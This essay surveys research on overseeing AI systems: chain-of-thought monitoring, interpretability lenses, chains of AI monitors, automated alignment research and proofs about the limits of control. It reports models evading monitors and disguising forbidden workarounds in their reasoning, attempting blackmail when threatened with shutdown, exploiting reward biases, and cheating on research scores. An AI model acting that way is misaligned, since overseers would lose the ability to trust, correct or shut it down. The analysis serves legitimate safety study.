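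Korbak and colleagues also called the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile. If developers reward reasoning for being short or looking inoffensive, it may become a worse guide to how the model reaches its decisions. Heavy training on results alone could let the written reasoning drift away from ordinary language. New designs might reason at length internally, without needing to write any of it down.

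### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in how much a monitor could learn from Astra's written reasoning. In its tests, a second model called the monitor reads Astra's reasoning on a task and has to work out something about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent ones that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

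Astra scored lower than Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. When it did write at length, most of the gap disappeared. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow the reasoning) from coverage (whether the reasoning includes what the reader needs). Astra mostly falls short on coverage.

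Some of the problem remained even in long reasoning. In one test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them as if Astra had reached them independently. When the reasoning was short, its wording could also mislead. In a coding test, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as a normal way of organising the program, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor that looks for an admission will miss a euphemism even if it isn't deliberate.

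Astra could also do far more without any written reasoning. In the earlier example, a model that can take fifty steps before writing anything down leaves no notes on a fifty-step plan. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task required it to write. The basic argument for reading the notes may therefore still hold, but for fewer tasks.

OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. One instruction was to think about anything except the question, and Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then answered correctly. A higher score means the model has more control over its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence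 for people. The news site Forkast nevertheless described Astra's higher score as an improvement in controllability.

It isn't clear why the reasoning became less legible. Forkast attributes the change to a design called recurrent depth. OpenAI is quite confident that design changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, though the design may still have contributed to the shorter notes. OpenAI is also fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it. It found that Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, which would fit Korbak and colleagues' worry about training on results, but this is only a correlation.

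Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, and in some cases it tried to after merely learning that a monitor was present. OpenAI released the model anyway because its alignment tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. This follows the advice of Korbak and colleagues, who wanted developers to publish such measurements and weigh them against other evidence. But the other evidence also depends partly on readable reasoning, because OpenAI analysed what Astra wrote for signs that it recognised tests. If a later model writes less, the measured rate of test recognition could fall even if the model recognises tests just as often.

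### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it uses to encode things such as a spider, a language or a planned rhyme. This field is called interpretability. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced a method for finding the representations that a model could put into words, and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models.

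At each layer, a model's state is a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in that list affects the words the model is likely to produce, now or later in the text. They averaged these effects over 1,000 passages, so that what remained was a general link between a pattern and a word and not an accident of one context. The result for each layer is a table of numbers called a Jacobian, which gives the method its name, the Jacobian lens. In simplified form:

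word scores = output table × average Jacobian × current state

The output table is the model's own final step for turning numbers into words. The highest-scoring words form a short list of what the current state inclines the model to say at some point, even if it never does. For the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the phrase nor the answer.

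A word on the list might still play no part in producing the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues intervened. They measured how strongly the state pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", then swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54 per cent of the time in the smallest of three models and 70 per cent of the time in the other two. Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the answer, and that the swap did not work simply because the "spider" pattern contained the number 8.

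The method leaves most of the model unexplained, since the patterns it finds never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's states. Some tasks nevertheless depend heavily on these patterns. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them at most of the layers where they matter, multi-step reasoning nearly collapsed, and translation, summarising and sonnet writing got much worse. Performance on simpler tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, hardly changed. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish text, it named the language as French but continued the text in fluent Spanish. Routine processing apparently doesn't depend on the patterns that the lens detects.

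Gurnee and colleagues say that a sufficiently practised behaviour might not pass through the part of the model they can read, and they don't claim that all misaligned reasoning does. A system could therefore pursue an aim out of something like habit, and their lens might miss it. The lens is also an approximation that mostly finds concepts the model can express in a single token.

### From a word to an aim

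Interpretability can sometimes distinguish between aims that look the same in a behavioural test. In one invented scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while it read the emails. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 per cent). This suggests that its good record had depended partly on recognising the test. Recognition wasn't the whole explanation, because the model still declined in the great majority of runs, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong. The 7 per cent figure also doesn't estimate how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real office, since the intervention put it into a state that ordinary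 use might never produce.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the lens's list even when the model was asked what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. An inspector who didn't know the aim would have had to pick them out of a list full of unremarkable words such as "chat" and "assistant".

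A suspicious word can have an innocent meaning. "Fake" appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read forged search results, where it correctly described someone else's deception. It also appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. To tell the two cases apart, a person has to check what the model was doing at the time.

The lens, like an ordinary test, can also miss a problem that appears only in certain situations. Another deliberately misaligned model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. After safety training, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as a coding agent. The lens showed words such as "trick" and "secretly" for coding requests but not for requests on other subjects. An inspector who examined only the model's conversations would have found nothing wrong, either in its behavior or through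 the lens.

The method has some independent support. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model whose internal numbers are public, according to the introduction to the commentary Anthropic invited from Dehaene and colleagues. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Is partial understanding enough?

In a 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, warn that people may come to depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026). VietnamPlus reports three trends behind the warning: AI systems increasingly design other AI systems, agents may come to communicate with one another in ways that people can't follow, and AI is building ever more detailed models of human behaviour.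 Horvitz and West also fear that people will lose interest in understanding systems that give them what they like. A council whose agents have caused no scandal for five years, for example, could easily decide that it no longer needs an inspector.

Astra's shorter reasoning fits this warning, while the Jacobian lens is evidence that researchers can still learn new things about these systems. People may understand more about AI each year and yet understand a smaller share of what it does.

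People don't need to understand a whole system to check it for a particular fault, and this is the best reply to Horvitz and West. Suppose the city suspects that its agents treat foreign applicants more harshly. It can change the nationality on otherwise identical files, search the agents' reasoning for mentions of nationality, or have researchers swap the model's internal pattern for one country with the pattern for another. If changing the nationality or the pattern raises refusals, the city has found a problem, even if it knows little about the rest of the model.

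The city can conclude much less from a negative result. The exchanges failed on 30 to 46 per cent of Gurnee and colleagues' questions, even though the model needed the concept to answer. Combining checks helps if they fail for different reasons. Two checks that each miss 40 per cent of faults would together miss 16 per cent if their failures were independent. But written reasoning and the Jacobian lens both show what a model can put into words, so both might miss a habit that it can't.

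AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* objects more broadly that an explanation simple enough for people to grasp tends to leave out edge cases, where risks often arise. This is a serious problem for certifying that the agents simply aim to apply the rules. It is less of a problem for a check on nationality, or for one that gives the agents a claim whose reviewer is known to misunderstand a rule. Such checks can eliminate some of the aims that fit the agents' record, but they can't establish that only one is left.

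The city would also need access to the model. If it rents its agents from a company, it can change the details on a file, but it can't inspect the model's internals and may not see the full reasoning. Even Apollo had only three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's rate of recognising tests with that of the older GPT-5.5.

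## Can AI systems supervise other AI systems for us?

The checks that might reveal what an AI system is aiming at take more time and expertise than a town hall has. Other AI systems could do much of this work, and some already do. For example, OpenAI had a second model monitor Astra's reasoning. A more ambitious proposal uses a chain of systems, like those Engels and colleagues modelled, in which each system checks a slightly stronger one. People check only the first system, which they understand fairly well, so they don't have to judge the last one directly.

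*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which AI also does much of the alignment research. People first confirm that Agent 0 isn't scheming, that is, strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on how to align Agent 1 with its developers' intentions, and together they estimate the probability that Agent 1 is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which helps assess Agent 2, and so on.

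Supporters of this plan hope that each agent will be only slightly more capable than the one before, so that the earlier one can still do the research the new one needs. People do less at every step, until their role resembles that of a funding body reading the results of a grant. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think the plan could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

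### How a chain fails

Suppose the chain has five links, in each of which a monitor approves the next system, and each approval has a 95 per cent chance of being right. If the links fail independently, the chance that all five approvals are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. With ten links, it falls to about 60 per cent. For all five approvals to have a 95 per cent chance of being right, each would have to be about 99 per cent reliable.

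A monitor can also wrongly reject a safe system, but that mostly causes delay. A wrong approval is worse because nothing further up the chain corrects it. If the second monitor is misaligned, people learn about the third system only through that monitor's reports, which may look the same as they would if supervision had worked at every step.

An obvious remedy is to put two monitors at each link and go ahead only if both approve. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistake.

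| How the two monitors at a link fail | Chance that one link holds | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|---|
| Always together | 95% | 77% |
| Together in half of the cases where either one fails alone or with the other | 96.7% | 84% |
| Independently | 99.75% | 99% |

The second monitor removes nearly all of the risk if it fails independently of the first, but adds nothing if the two always fail together. Shared failures make a chain of single monitors more reliable. If all five links could only fail together, the chain would hold 95 per cent of the time instead of 77. But shared failures also make backups much less useful, and people would need those backups because they can't check the upper links themselves.

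A monitor may also share blind spots with the system it checks. Suppose it caught 95 of 100 errors in a fair trial, but those errors came from a different type of system. If 20 of every 100 errors that the city's agents make come from a blind spot they share with the monitor, it will miss those 20 and catch 95 per cent of the other 80, for a total of 76.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of different language models are. Good models often agree simply because they are right. If two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent by chance. An existing measure, which the researchers extended, counts only the agreement beyond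 that:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models are right or wrong together on 91 per cent of the questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. The extended measure also distinguishes between models that give the same wrong answer and models that give different wrong answers, and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

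Nine models then judged other models' answers to difficult questions without being given the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, at 51 per cent against the smaller Qwen model's 41 per cent.

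Buying a monitor from another company may not prevent shared mistakes. In a study of 130 models that compared only pairs from different developers, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The results are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models now well behind the best, so they don't show how often today's agents would miss the same harmful action. But they are a good reason to measure how independent two monitors are before relying on both.

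### Safeguards that AI helped to build

Monitors can also fail together because AI systems helped to build the tests and tools behind them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, which is easier to show than that it was aligned.

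The reviewers saw a risk of circularity in the company's internal use of the model, because AI helps to build, evaluate and interpret the safety systems meant to constrain AI. A misaligned model could weaken the tests that its successor has to pass. The company could have another AI system check the tests, but then somebody would have to check that system too.

Barrett and colleagues rated this danger as low to moderate but rising. They had little contact with DeepMind and didn't know which teams used the model or how people supervised it, so their analysis identifies a possible failure rather than one that happened.

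The reviewers found a less dramatic route more plausible. A team lets AI write documentation and simple tests, the work is good, and the team gradually hands over more of it and checks less. Eventually nobody understands the software well enough to notice when something goes wrong. They call this a functional loss of control, and it can happen even if the AI is aligned with the company's intentions. In the benefits office, officials might still get the monitor's report every morning but no longer know what the monitor counts as an error.

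### Can AI do the alignment research?

The evidence that AI can do useful alignment research is more encouraging, at least when people can say exactly what they want fixed. Anthropic's earlier experiment, in which copies of Claude closed almost the whole gap in weak-to-strong training, covered only one problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, covered ten problems, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, revealing private information and making claims that a source doesn't support.

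For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then shared the result so the other four could build on it. The agents knew the names of the tests but never saw the questions, and they weren't allowed to make the small model imitate a stronger one. The score for each test was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, similar to the measure used in weak-to-strong training.

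Each fault had three to five such tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean. If a method closes 64 per cent of the gap on one test and 16 per cent on another, the geometric mean is 32 per cent, while the ordinary average is 40. If it closes none of the gap on one test, the combined score is zero. The agents therefore had to improve the model on every test, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

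For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another test that the agents didn't know about. Selected methods also improved models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The result shows that running many experiments can beat an expert's untested proposal, which is useful, but it is weak evidence about who has better judgement.

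Chen and colleagues reported confirmed cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), none of which produced a method they reported as a success. Usually, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. However, the agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, and the same model approved their code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating. The 2.4 per cent therefore leaves out any cheating that the model failed to recognise.

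A smaller experiment comes closer to a link in the proposed chain. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples. But the agent had optimised for that same audit, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 also differed very little in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

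### Research without a clear score

People already knew how to test for all ten faults. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about tasks without a clear standard of success, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one, and combining many results into a single estimate of risk.

Suppose Agent 1 writes ten papers, each of which suggests that Agent 2 isn't scheming. If each paper had an independent 20 per cent chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is false and invalidates them all, the real risk is at least 10 per cent. Each paper may be careful and accurate about its own experiment, and the mistake arises only when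 someone combines the results as if they were independent.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI. One reason is that training rewards research that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

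In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such errors. Physicists long believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and experiments helped to change their minds. A developer can't rely on this process if deploying a dangerous system is the experiment that reveals the error.

This argument is about future research, and many of the errors agents make now are fairly easy to catch. But the argument fits the one open-ended trial by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Their agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalize from, but they suggest that an agent can run a research project long before it can judge whether the result is good.

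### How much have companies already handed over?

AI companies are already delegating work to AI systems, although this question isn't settled. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models in rating who led the work.

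Neither figure measures how much control people have given up. An engineer who lets Claude write a program may still decide what the program should do and test it thoroughly, and Anthropic says people supervise the work Claude leads. More informative measures would be how often people reject that work and how many of the tests it must pass are written by people.

### When misaligned systems spread

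So far, each link has had one or two monitors. But a large organisation may run thousands of AI systems and regularly replace some versions with others. Mohseni models what happens when the monitors come from the same population as the systems they check. In his model, alignment means alignment with people in general.

Suppose aligned systems leave people 10 per cent of their resources and keep 90 per cent. Misaligned systems leave people nothing, but monitors catch 80 per cent of them and take half the resources of those they catch. The expected sanction is therefore 40 per cent, so misaligned systems keep 60 per cent on average and grow more slowly than aligned ones.

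Misaligned monitors, however, don't report anybody. If half of the population is misaligned, the expected sanction falls to 0.2. At 75 per cent it falls to 0.1, which is exactly what aligned systems give up. Above that level, misaligned systems keep more than aligned ones and take over. In general:

tipping point = 1 − (share left to people ÷ expected sanction at the start)

If monitors catch only 25 per cent of misaligned systems at the start, the expected sanction is 0.125 and the tipping point drops to 20 per cent. A population in which 30 per cent of the systems are misaligned would recover in the first case but deteriorate in this one. If the expected sanction starts below 0.1, even a few misaligned systems can spread. Mohseni thinks detection may get harder as systems become more capable, so a population could cross the tipping point even if the number of misaligned systems stays the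 same.

He recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor. The expected sanction then stays at 0.4 however many systems are misaligned, and misaligned systems continue to become less common. But different companies' models can make similar mistakes, so a monitor from another supplier may still be less independent than it seems.

The result depends on the assumption that systems which keep more resources spread faster. The city could avoid this by choosing its agents on other grounds, but officials with a tight budget might well renew the agents that pay out least. If all the agents are copies of one model, a single faulty update could also make the whole population misaligned overnight, pushing it past any tipping point.

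### Alignment that has to keep paying

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how selection could favour alignment with people in general. As in Mohseni's model, helping people reduces a system's own growth. But copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can disable many of them at once, and people may choose to restore the helpful systems first.

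In an invented example, a line of self-serving AI systems doubles every year for nine years, while a helpful line grows by 80 per cent a year. In the tenth year, a failure hits both lines. Only 1 per cent of the self-serving line survives, but people restore the helpful line to half its previous size. The self-serving line ends up at about 5 times its original size and the helpful line at about 99 times. The example shows how people's help after a rare disaster can outweigh slower growth in every ordinary year.

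This approach works only while people can tell which systems helped them and those systems need people to recover. Both conditions can fail. AI systems may become able to restore themselves, or there may be so many of them that human help makes little difference to most. Working out which systems deserve help also takes time and money, but everybody shares the benefits, so people have a reason to leave it to others.

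People could instead refuse to deploy systems that fail an evaluation. Lo and Zhao find that this can establish alignment, but if the evaluation is imperfect, very strong penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply. Once the restrictions end, alignment gradually erodes unless people continue to reward it. Mohseni's model has no such reward for helping people, but in both models alignment lasts only while aligned systems have an advantage, so a trusted first monitor can't guarantee that every later system will be aligned.

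### Choosing only the first monitor

Suppose the city's officials choose and test the first monitor, and each monitor then chooses and tests the next. The officials can still set a goal, but each later monitor works from its predecessor's interpretation of it. An instruction to refuse fraudulent claims might become an instruction to refuse claims that resemble past fraud, and then to refuse claims with unusual documents. Each change looks small, but the last rule would hurt many honest tenants.

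The officials would notice only the problems that reach them through the chain, and to correct one they would have to find the link where it began. They would be rather like voters who elect a leader, who then appoints a successor, who appoints the next. The voters had a real choice at the start, but it gives them little influence over the fifth leader.

People at the town hall would keep more control if they tested each monitor themselves, for example by planting known errors for it to find. This would show whether the fourth monitor still catches a wrongful refusal, but not whether it catches errors too subtle for them to invent, which are the main reason for having a fourth monitor.

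People could also keep deciding what to test. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the methods the agents find. This would leave people with real influence over the result, but only for problems they know about. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no test because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models.

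Finally, the city could use a shorter chain. Two links that are each 95 per cent reliable both hold about 90 per cent of the time, and officials have a better chance of understanding both monitors. The city would have to do without the most capable systems, but that may be reasonable for decisions it can't reverse.

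## Has reliable control been proved impossible?

Better methods might solve problems such as tired reviewers and monitors that share blind spots. But some researchers claim that no method could give people full control over advanced AI, and they support this with mathematical proofs. If they were right, a society that relied on controlling its machines would be relying on something that can't exist. Nobody seriously disputes the oldest of these proofs, but they are about very general classes of systems. Whether they apply to the AI that people use depends largely on whether that AI has to belong to one of those classes.

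### Will this program ever stop?

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program isn't enough, because one that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no test can work for every program and input.

To see why, imagine somebody has written the test. We can then write a program that applies the test to itself and does the opposite of what the test predicts. The program runs forever if the test predicts that it will stop, and stops if the test predicts that it will run forever, so the test is wrong either way. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no program can finish and give the right yes-or-no answer in every case.

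Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extended this result from stopping to harm. Their proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Assume that a test can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program that can't affect the outside world, and ask whether it will ever stop.
3. Write a new program that first runs the old one and then, if the old one stops, does something harmful.
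4. The new program harms people only if the old one stops. The harm test would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The harmful action could be anything, such as cancelling every tenant's rent payment. Henry Gordon Rice had already proved a more general result in 1953. Under Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no test can determine correctly for every program whether it has that property. "Never underpays a tenant" and "follows the council's instructions" are both such properties.

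Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input. If so, the troublesome programs are among those it might run, and no control strategy can reliably block the harmful ones while allowing the rest. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond this. The theorem rules out only an algorithm that is right about every case. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, and that in the best case the error rate could be arbitrarily small, though never zero.

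### Programs designed for checking

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Researchers have also formally verified much larger programs, including an operating system, and engineers can write code to make such proofs easier.

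An example that Alfonseca and colleagues use to support their argument now supports this reply, because it shows that people can solve a particular case of a problem that is undecidable in general. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all programs of its size. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, even size five was unsettled, because nobody knew whether about 40 programs of that size would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case of that size. The champion is a program from 1989 that stops after 47,176,870 steps.

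Time limits help too. No method can tell for every program whether it will ever take a harmful action, but we can find out whether a program does so in its first million steps by simulating those steps. The city can also enforce a limit by cutting off any task after a minute. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes designing AI systems so that they always stop. This guarantees that a check of what the agent does with one particular claim will finish. It doesn't make the agent harmless, since an agent can cancel a tenant's rent in under a second.

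A safety test can also be useful even if it wrongly rejects some safe programs. Rice's theorem rules out a test that approves every safe program and rejects every unsafe one, but it doesn't rule out a test that rejects every unsafe program along with many safe ones. The theorem also covers only what programs do, not how they are built. An inspector can therefore check that an agent has no connection to the payment system, and conclude that it can't pay anybody directly, without predicting anything else about it. The city would lose some good agents by relying on such tests, but that may be acceptable.

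These replies are more convincing for ordinary software than for today's AI. Engineers who prove things about an operating system wrote it with the proof in mind, while a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. The question is decidable in principle by checking every input, but there are too many inputs to check in practice. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^50 possible inputs of only ten tokens, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need far longer than the age of the universe.

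### Agents that run their own code

In its reply, CSER also suggested that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That was reasonable in 2021, but companies now sell agents that write and run code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that this brings back the halting problem.

A language model alone does a limited amount of calculation for each token. The problem arises when it can run a program on a computer, read the result and continue. In the proof, an agent runs one program and, if that finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether it will run the dangerous program therefore requires predicting whether the first one stops. Even if we know everything about the agent's very simple design, we may be unable to tell, because the uncertainty comes from the first program.

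Franco and Gershenson also show that bounds on the agent's context, values and running time make the problem decidable, but that it is then PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a perfect debate could settle, and every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that no method can certify an arbitrary agent's safety for all future time, but that a check that looks only a limited number of steps ahead can be efficient. These results don't conflict, because the two papers model agents differently. Whether a bounded version of the problem can be solved in a practical amount of time depends on the bounds chosen.

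The benefits office could give its agents only five tools, such as reading a file or approving a payment, and end every task after 100 steps. That still allows 5^100 sequences of actions, or about 10^70, but the office doesn't need to examine them all to rule out double payments. If the payment system rejects a second payment to the same tenant in the same month, no sequence can produce one, whatever the agent's goal. This is probably the most useful kind of guarantee for the city, but it is narrow, because the rule doesn't prevent an agent from refusing the first payment.

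Combining such guarantees takes care. Franco and Gershenson find that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, if one agent may update tenants' bank details and another may pay whatever account is on file, together they could divert the rent, though neither could do so alone.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can tell in general, from a system's present safety certificate, whether the system will still be safe after it modifies itself. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of staying safe through a change. He accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system, but concludes that a lasting certificate is available only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing, which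 he regards as narrow rather than general AI.

This conclusion seems too strong. His theorem rules out a method that works for every self-modifying system, but the city could require a new proof for each update and refuse any update without one. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code. Gumbau Mezquita describes it as a sacrifice, because people have to give up generality, speed or exactness to get it. That is fair, but it doesn't prove that reliable control is impossible.

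He also argues that a second AI system can't solve the problem, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must be general too, and so needs its own supervisor. This is a good objection to a chain of monitors that rely on their own judgement. It is weaker if the AI being audited has to supply a formal proof, because a simple program can check the proof, as in mathematics. But for many important things about an AI system, such as whether its advice is wise, there is no proof to check.

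### Yampolskiy's dilemma

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader case that doesn't depend on one theorem. In *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), he argues that humanity can't remain safely in full control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He chooses the hardest problem, controlling a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, but grants that people can completely control a program that plays noughts and crosses.

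Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger wants it to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
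| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from exercise |

The passenger decides less with each row. Under explicit control, the car carries out her orders, including any that are mistaken or malicious. Under delegated control, she may be safer and healthier, but the car is in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that people can have control or safety, but not both.

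The table is useful because it separates alignment from control, which are easy to confuse. A system could be very well aligned with people in general and still leave them with no control. But the dilemma isn't a proof, because a passenger can have a good deal of both control and safety if she chooses the destination, leaves the braking to the car and can take the wheel when she dislikes the route. The dispute is over whether people could keep such an arrangement with a far more capable system, and listing the four kinds doesn't settle that.

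Yampolskiy's conclusion also depends on his standard. He thinks the best we can hope for is safer AI, and that this isn't enough because a single failure might end humanity. If control has to be perfect, he is probably right that nobody will achieve it. But reliable control is a lower standard, and people have never had perfect control over armies or nuclear reactors either. The difficult part is deciding how small the chance of a failure that ends humanity has to be.

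His argument about the burden of proof is stronger. When he looked for earlier work on whether the problem is solvable, he found personal opinions and a few probability estimates, but no rigorous argument on either side. The lack of an impossibility proof is therefore not a reason to expect success.

Yampolskiy also quotes an argument that nobody can control all AI at once. Even if one system is provably safe, somebody could copy it, remove the restrictions and distribute the result, or build a separate system without restrictions. This seems right as a warning, but it is mostly about what people might do. How easily they could do it depends on who has the model and the compute, and on whether anyone enforces rules about them.

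### Eight responses to 64 disturbances

In the 1950s, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated the law of requisite variety in exact form. It applies to regulators, meaning anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. If a regulator has 8 possible responses to 64 equally distinct disturbances, it can't limit the outcomes to fewer than 8.

The proof is a counting argument. The possible outcomes can be written in a table with a row for each of the 64 disturbances and a column for each of the 8 responses. "Equally distinct" means that the same response to two different disturbances gives two different outcomes, so no outcome appears twice in a column. Each outcome therefore appears at most 8 times in the table. The regulator picks one cell in each row, which makes 64 cells. One outcome can fill at most 8 of them, so there must be at least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 different outcomes.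 To get the same outcome every time, the regulator would need 64 responses.

The law doesn't mention intelligence, and its assumption about distinct disturbances often fails. That failure matters for human supervisors, because a more capable system can presumably create more kinds of disturbance than they have responses. An official who reopens a file and gives it to a caseworker can correct a misread payslip, a lost letter or a wrong income limit with the same response. Switching off the agents ends all of their activity, whatever they might have done next. Both responses have drawbacks, but each deals with many kinds of disturbance.

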